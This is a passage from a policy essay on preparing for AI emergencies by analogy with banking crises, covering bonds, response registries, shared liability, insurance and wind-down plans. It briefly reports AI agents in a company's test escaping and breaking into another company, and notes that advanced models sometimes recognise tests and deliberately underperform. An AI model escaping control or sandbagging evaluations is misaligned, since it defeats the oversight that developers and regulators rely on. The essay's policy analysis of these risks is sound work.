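A bond can also make companies act too readily. If most alarms are false, as in the earlier example, a company that had to shut down at every alarm would usually do so unnecessarily. It would be better to tie the bond to first steps that cause little disruption, such as answering the agency's call within 30 minutes, saving the logs and restricting new accounts.

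The panel may choose the wrong scenarios. Mengesha notes that a narrow library of scenarios would miss new dangers and a very broad one would be impossible to prepare for. Companies will want fewer scenarios, and agencies may want more to extend their authority. A panel meeting in early 2026 might have concentrated on criminals misusing commercial models and overlooked the possibility that AI agents in a company's own test would break into another company. Reports of near misses would help, since OpenAI had evidence of its agents' escapes weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face.

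If the developer's plan to keep hospitals connected were public, the intruders in the payment case would know to steal a hospital's password first. Mengesha suggests publishing the scenarios but limiting access to the plans. This would hide the plans from attackers, but it would also keep the public from noticing when a company breaks its pledge. The authority could publish the dates and scores of exercises, and any forfeited bonds, without revealing the plans.

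Competition law is another obstacle. Rival developers that agree on when to withdraw products, or tell each other how much spare capacity they have, may look like a cartel. They would run less risk if each filed its response plan with a public authority that passed on only what the others needed in an emergency. A legislature could also grant a narrow exemption, as the US Congress did in 2015 for companies that share information about cyber threats. An exemption for AI developers should not cover prices or ordinary release dates.

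Even with a good plan, something unforeseen will sometimes happen. Suppose a developer has promised to withdraw its model within an hour, but discovers that the payment network's defenders are using the same model to repair the damage. Withdrawing the model would help the intruders, but if the developer kept it running, it would forfeit its bond. An exception is needed here, but people may come to expect exceptions, as they did with suspensions of the 1844 limit on Bank of England lending. An official, not the developer, should decide whether to grant one, and should have to record the reason at the time. If nobody can reach the official within minutes, the developer should be able to act on its own judgement and argue afterwards that it should keep its bond.

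### Making a plan hold

A registry could combine several ways of enforcing its plans.

| Means | Why a company would follow the plan | Main weakness | Most useful for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic rule | Software acts before anyone can hesitate | False alarms, and people who learn to exploit the trigger | Fast steps that are easy to reverse |
| Bond | Inaction costs more than action | Disputes over the trigger, and companies that can afford to lose the money | Duties a company might otherwise put off |
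| Contract | The other party can claim damages | Slow courts, and parties that agree to waive the duty | Fallback service and notice to customers |
| Publicity | A broken promise damages the company's reputation | Companies can revise their promises | Conduct that outsiders can check |

Automatic rules are the most binding option, provided staff cannot switch them off during an emergency. Being so binding also makes them the worst choice for a plan that may be wrong. Contracts work well between a hospital and its supplier, because both know what they need and can enforce the terms. They are less useful to the payment network, which has no contract with the developer and could not enforce the developer's promises to others.

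Publicizing safety pledges takes little effort and already has some effect. Anthropic says its original policy led it to build better filters against help with biological weapons, even though it later dropped the promise to pause. Publicity is probably more effective at getting companies to take moderately demanding steps like this than at getting them to accept a pause that could lose them their place in the market.

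Larger bonds might still not be enough to make a company shut down its model. A company that earns $20 billion a year from one model would lose about $380 million in revenue during a week's shutdown. Unless it expected the incident to hurt it as well, shutting down would be cheaper only if the bond were at least roughly that large. Smaller developers could not deposit that much, so the bond would have to rise with revenue. The government would also need the power to order a shutdown, in case a company still preferred to lose its bond.

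## Where the comparison with banking holds and where it fails

A registry of response plans would give AI companies terms written down before an emergency, as banks already have. But Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, finds AI counterparts for six mechanisms from the Basel III banking standard and none for the lender of last resort. When safeguards fail in finance, Mehta writes, central banks can supply the system with large amounts of cash. Nobody has an equivalent tool for an AI system that has begun to spread against its developer's wishes.

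The table shows whether the comparison with banking holds for each feature. These judgments are inferences from the events of 2023 and 2026, and Mehta did not make them.

| Feature | Bank run | AI emergency | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | The law names who may lend | A law or contract can name who may restrict a model | Yes |
| Known terms | Banks know what they can borrow against | Companies can know what triggers a measure and what ends it | Yes |
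| Resources placed in advance | Collateral at the central bank | A fallback model, reserved machines, staff on call | Yes |
| A body that acts when private firms won't | The central bank | A regulator able to order a halt | Yes, where one exists |
| What the rescuer supplies | Money, which it can create | Chips, trained staff and safe models, which it can't | No |
| What help does | Keeps the bank open | May have to stop the model | Only in part |
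| Deciding who qualifies | Collateral has a price, though experts may dispute it | No accepted test shows within hours that a model is safe | No |
| Undoing the measure | The borrower repays | Nobody can recall released parameters | No |
| Side effects | A loan harms few people at first | A shutdown can harm everyone who relies on the model | No |

### Preparation

The comparison holds for the first four rows because neither a banking emergency nor an AI emergency leaves time to arrange what they list. Silicon Valley Bank had plenty of securities but could not get them to the Federal Reserve in time. In June 2026, American officials wanted to restrict two AI models, and the legal tool available to them was an export rule.

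Agreeing on the response in advance also affects whether a company reports a danger. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) warns that a developer that finds dangerous biological abilities in its next model may hesitate to tell a government whose reaction it can't predict. Banks that delay using the discount window behave similarly. A developer would probably report sooner if it expected a 48-hour restriction on biology questions instead of a worldwide ban.

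The need for a public body is similar too. In a panic, each bank hoards its cash because lending to a rival might ruin it, even though all of them would be safer if one lent. A cloud company would have to pay for shutting down a customer it suspects, even though the shutdown would mostly protect other people. A public body can act in both cases because it doesn't have to make a profit by doing so.

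### A sound bank and a sound service

Suppose the company that runs the hospitals' AI service has money, good software and loyal customers when the developer withdraws the model. Like a solvent bank in a run, the company has lost one thing it normally gets easily, and it would recover if somebody supplied a replacement for a few weeks.

Bagehot's distinction between sound and unsound borrowers is useful here. A service that would work properly with a replacement model deserves help. A service that was already giving patients wrong doses before the incident is more like an insolvent bank, and a new model would only keep it running longer.

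Both kinds of firm also tend to get into trouble together. *The AI Resilience Gap* points out that when a widely used model fails, every firm that relies on it is affected at once, and no firm can see how many others rely on the same model. Britain's Critical Third Parties regime addresses this in finance by letting regulators oversee suppliers that many financial firms depend on. It doesn't cover hospitals, which would need something similar.

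The comparison with banking is weaker when a model has to be replaced. A pound from the central bank is worth the same as a pound from a depositor, but a replacement model makes different mistakes from the original.

### Money, chips and people

A central bank can lend as much of its own currency as it chooses, but no government can quickly produce more chips. Leicht and Phillips-Robins write that officials cited a shortage of computing power when the White House reportedly delayed giving Mythos to more firms. They add that if the government ever has to choose between military and private use of scarce chips, it will have made the important decisions months or years earlier, when it let companies sell chips abroad.

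A government could take computers away from less urgent work, but their users would then have to do without them. This makes Bagehot's Bank of England, whose reserve could run out, a closer comparison than a modern central bank. But charging a high price, as Bagehot advised for loans, would be a poor way to ration computing power because a trading firm could outbid a hospital, so a list of priorities seems better.

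Skilled people may be the scarcest resource in an AI incident. A central bank can lend against government bonds without knowing much about the borrower's other business, but diagnosing a misbehaving model takes expertise, and most of the people who have it work for the model's developer, whose judgement is in question.

Leicht and Phillips-Robins think a few weeks of access to Mythos might have been enough for software companies to find and fix flaws in their software. Vaccines and stocks of protective equipment take far longer to produce, so emergency access to a model would do little against a biological threat if nobody had prepared them beforehand.

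### When help means stopping

A loan gives a bank time, which usually helps if the bank is sound. A dangerous model can do more harm the longer it runs, so lending's basic aim of keeping the institution going can be the opposite of what an AI incident requires.

But bank regulators can also close a firm. They closed Silicon Valley Bank on a Friday, and by Monday its customers could use all their money, although its shareholders lost their investment. This is probably a better guide for AI than the loan is. Officials would stop the dangerous model and, as part of the same decision, move essential users to a fallback.

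Pairing a shutdown with a substitute matters because the shutdown itself can spread harm. A closed bank's customers need only money, which the state can supply over a weekend, but hospitals that rely on a halted model need a working replacement. Without one, the shutdown may hurt more people than the incident would have. A central bank lending to a sound bank mainly risks losing money, while an official who halts a model has to weigh one group's safety against another's, often without knowing how large either group is.

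### Valuing a model

The collapse of Silicon Valley Bank showed how hard it is to judge a bank's solvency, but the people arguing about it had bond prices and a balance sheet to work from. Mehta notes that AI has no accounting identity to audit and no market in which a developer's partners continually reprice its risk.

Mehta proposes several substitutes. One counts the hours experts have spent attacking a model, giving less weight to testers who depend on the developer or have limited access. Mehta compares this measure to the haircut a lender takes on volatile collateral. Full access to the model's internals has a weight of 1.0, and ordinary use from outside has a weight of 0.2. Suppose a developer's own staff, with an independence weight of 0.3, test a model for 1,000 hours with full access, and outsiders, with an independence weight of 1, test it for 500 hours as ordinary users. The staff's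 hours count as 300 and the outsiders' as 100, for a total of 400. A model with a low total would face tighter restrictions.

The measure, whose weights Mehta calls placeholders, would be quick to look up in an emergency if someone had kept the records. But it measures testing effort, and Mehta accepts that a heavily tested model isn't always safer. Valuing a bond also doesn't change how it behaves, whereas there is evidence that advanced models sometimes recognise a test and deliberately perform worse.

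Mehta anticipates the objection that such ratios could give false assurance by resembling bank regulation without the conditions that make it work. Mehta proposes treating them as measurements to try out in exercises, which is reasonable but means officials can't rely on them yet. Leicht and Phillips-Robins say evaluation standards "cannot be spun up at the eleventh hour".

Testers could probably answer narrower questions within hours, such as whether other models can do what a reported bypass unlocks or whether an agent still stops when told to.

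Uncertainty is more dangerous when a mistake is permanent. A central bank that lends too generously usually loses only money, but nobody can recall a model's parameters once people have downloaded them. Halting an AI system needlessly can also do permanent harm, for example if it causes a patient to get the wrong dose.

### Whom to rescue

A rescue could help ordinary users, essential services or the developer, and moral hazard works differently for each.

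Ordinary users, such as a small firm that writes its letters with AI, can do little about a model's safety. Helping them would hardly make anyone take more risks with AI, though it might discourage users from keeping a backup. They can usually wait, so refunds under their contracts seem sufficient.

Essential services need help quickly, but if they expect the government to provide it, they may see a fallback as a waste of money. Suppose a hospital group can reserve a fallback for $158,000 a year, the standby fee in the earlier example. Each year the group has a 10 per cent chance of losing its model, which would cost $4 million without the fallback and nothing with it. The expected annual loss without the fallback is $400,000, so the fallback is worth buying. If the group expects the government to cover three-quarters of the loss, its own expected loss is only $100,000, which is less than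 the fee, so it does better not to buy the fallback.

A government that requires fallbacks in advance could also check that they work and, after the emergency, charge any group that neglected its own.

The most serious problem is that developers may become careless if they expect the government to limit their losses. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, calls this "charity hazard" and sees two conditions for it in AI. A catastrophe has to be large enough for the government to step in, and the government has to regard the industry as too important to let fail. Trout considers the first condition met until experts can rule out more of the dangers, and the second increasingly likely.

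Trout's account of government help includes bailouts, but also emergency containment, relief for victims, and favourable loans or contracts that let the company recover faster. After the *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill, the companies responsible relied on the government's emergency services, even if they eventually reimbursed it.

The government would be foolish to withhold its experts from a developer that can't stop its own model. It can send them at once and bill the developer later. A large bill might make a developer slow to ask for help, so the law could reduce it for developers that report promptly. The government can send experts and charge for them without having to keep the developer in business.

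Trout also points out that a developer may expect a disaster to bring harsh regulation instead of a rescue, which would give it less reason to be careless. Developers' expectations probably depend on how the government treats the first serious case.

### A fall in AI investment

AI companies could also need money because investors have lost confidence in them. *After the AI Crash* (Ramzanali, 2026) treats a crisis of over-investment separately from a national security incident. The distinction matters because every model may keep working normally during a financial crash, and a company with plenty of cash can still have a dangerous model.

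In November 2025 OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested a federal "backstop" for investment in AI infrastructure, then backed away from the idea after a public outcry. The Open Markets Institute's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires* argues against any such rescue, partly because "tech companies are not banks". They don't hold the money people use to pay their bills, and a court can freeze their assets without freezing everyone else's. A technology company that is solvent but short of cash can file for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which holds off its creditors while it renegotiates its debts.

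The institute is also sceptical of companies that call themselves solvent because their assets will be worth more one day. AI chips last less than ten years and lose value quickly as better ones appear, so they are poor collateral for a long loan. A central bank can hold a government bond until it matures, but chips would lose value while a lender held them.

These arguments make a strong case against rescuing shareholders but are less complete on protecting customers. Bankruptcy stops creditors from seizing the servers, but it doesn't provide money for electricity. General Motors and Chrysler, which the institute's own history of bailouts covers, went through bankruptcy in weeks, with government loans to keep them operating. A hospital that relies on an AI model would also need someone to fund the model during the developer's bankruptcy, whoever ended up owning the developer.

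Ramzanali also opposes bailouts, and wants the public to get something in return for any relief firms do receive, such as the shares the government took in AIG. Ramzanali also wants Congress to turn data centres left idle by a crash into a public cloud. No government seems to have built an emergency reserve for hospitals, and part of that cloud could serve as one, though Ramzanali does not propose this.

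An incident could also cause a financial crisis. Ramzanali describes AI, cloud and chip companies that own parts of one another, so trouble at one can spread quickly to the rest. If officials halt a leading model, its developer may soon have trouble paying its debts, and investors will press for an early restart. Awrey (2021), in *The Puzzling Divergence of the Lender of Last Resort Regimes*, describes last-resort lending as the final defence before taxpayer-funded bailouts. AI developers have no lender of last resort, so restarting the model could look like the cheapest way to save the company. To resist that pressure, the people who decide whether a model is safe to restart should have no responsibility for the developer's finances.

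### Other ways to pay for losses

Three other arrangements deal with losses more directly than last-resort lending would. The timings in the table are estimates.

| Arrangement | Who pays | When money arrives | What it can't do during the emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared residual liability | The developer at fault, then its competitors | After a judgment or settlement, perhaps years later | Stop the model or supply another |
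| Compulsory insurance | Insurers, out of premiums | First relief within days if arranged beforehand | Supply a model, or pay beyond the policy limit |
| Planned wind-down | Shareholders and creditors, with a reserve for running costs | At once, if the reserve exists | Contain a dangerous model at a financially healthy company |

#### Shared residual liability

In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) proposes that when a leading developer causes a catastrophe and can't pay for all the damage, the other leading developers must cover the rest. Each would pay in proportion to its own riskiness, which a formula would estimate from figures such as computing power and revenue. The proposal is based on the American system in which insurance companies cover the policyholders of a failed insurer.

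Suppose a catastrophe causes $100 billion of damage and the developer at fault can pay $30 billion. Four competitors with risk scores of 40, 30, 20 and 10 would split the remaining $70 billion in proportion to their scores, paying $28 billion, $21 billion, $14 billion and $7 billion. If the riskiest had reduced its score to 30 beforehand, it would have paid about $23.3 billion, saving nearly $5 billion. Each company therefore has a reason to become safer and to monitor the others.

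Friedman's main protection against moral hazard is to make the developer at fault pay all it can before anyone else contributes. But Friedman also sees a case for keeping some developers in business, such as one close to a major safety breakthrough, because a failed company's staff and assets might go to someone less scrupulous. Competitors could then lend the money, and the developer would repay it over time. This exception brings back the prospect of rescue, since nearly every failing developer will claim to be close to a breakthrough.

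The nuclear industry provides a less encouraging precedent. Since 1975, American operators have had to share the excess costs of a major accident, but they pay only afterwards. Trout notes that they did not form an effective body to police themselves until after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. AI developers might be equally slow. A catastrophe would probably also cut the value of every AI company at once, leaving the competitors less able to pay when payment was due. Friedman acknowledges that the scheme also depends on courts finding the first developer liable.

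It could still help a little during an emergency, because a competitor that might have to pay for the damage has a reason to lend engineers, share warnings or take on stranded customers.

#### Compulsory insurance

Insurers don't currently want to cover AI catastrophes. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic already can't buy enough cover for lawsuits much smaller than the catastrophes experts fear. Trout prefers a mutual, an insurer owned by the companies it covers, which would charge riskier developers more and inspect them all. If the industry doesn't form one, the government could require cover and make insurers provide it through a shared pool. Trout works for a start-up that insures AI, but says the research predates that job and the company didn't fund it.

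Insurance can also make companies careless, so the benefit depends on how well the insurer monitors its customers. Trout's best evidence is again nuclear power. By the 1970s, insurers estimated one serious incident in every 400 years of a reactor's operation, while a government report estimated one in every 20,000 years. The insurers were roughly right. But AI models change much faster than reactors, so an insurer's estimate for a model might be out of date within months.

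Nuclear insurers are also part of the government's emergency plan, with staff ready to make immediate payments and handle claims. Of the alternatives, this is the closest to a lender of last resort, because money reaches people during the emergency. In an AI incident, such payments would let a displaced family rent a room, but they wouldn't give a hospital a working model. An insurer could help prevent that problem beforehand by refusing to cover a developer that hasn't tested its shutdown controls.

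The main weakness of insurance is its policy limits. Trout estimates that commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) warns that a single AI failure could cause losses no insurer can absorb. It proposes strict liability, under which victims would not have to prove that the developer was careless. Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) also favours strict liability, but would cap it and place it on the developer alone, as nuclear law does with plant operators.

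Insurers may also withdraw just when people most want cover. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 cost insurers $32.5 billion, they cut back terrorism cover so sharply that major building projects stalled and the government had to intervene. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes making the government the insurer of last resort from the start. Developers would pay it compulsory fees based on experts' estimates of the risk they pose, and the money would help fund safety research. A government can pay far more than an insurer, but no payment could adequately compensate for a catastrophe that kills millions of people, so the fees would be useful mainly for making developers more careful.

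#### Planned wind-down

Since the Dodd-Frank Act, the largest American banks have had to write "living wills". *Too Scared to Use* (Zhang, 2026) describes these as plans for failing safely. Mehta's AI equivalent is a plan for interrupting or retiring a dangerous model, and writing one would reveal hidden dependencies before a crisis.

A developer's plan could name who would run the model for essential customers, who would maintain its safeguards and who would guard the parameters. If serving those customers costs $2 million a day and they need 60 days to move elsewhere, the developer would also have to set aside $120 million to fund the plan, where its creditors can't reach it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) suggests obligations that grow with a company's importance to the whole system, as they do for the largest banks, so a small developer might need only a short plan.

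Ordinary bankruptcy law would leave much of this unsettled. The law firm Baker Donelson says in *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* that it can be hard to identify what a failed AI company owns, since the law commonly protects a model's parameters only as trade secrets, if at all. Creditors will want the parameters sold for the highest price, and the highest bidder might remove the model's safeguards. The plan should therefore restrict who can buy the parameters and say when the company must destroy them.

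Banks' experience suggests keeping such plans practical. In May 2026 Jonathan Gould, the US Comptroller of the Currency, abstained from a vote on the largest banks' plans, citing "fundamental issues" with the process (Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, 2026). A month later the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation proposed dropping more than half of what its own rule requires in banks' plans. Cleary Gottlieb's *FDIC Proposes Overhaul of Resolution Planning Rule for Insured Depository Institutions* (2026) explains that the agency wants to concentrate on the operational information it would need when a bank fails. For an AI developer, that might mean a current list of essential customers, the location of every copy of the model, and the names of the people who can switch each copy off. This information would be just as useful during an incident at a company in no danger of bankruptcy.
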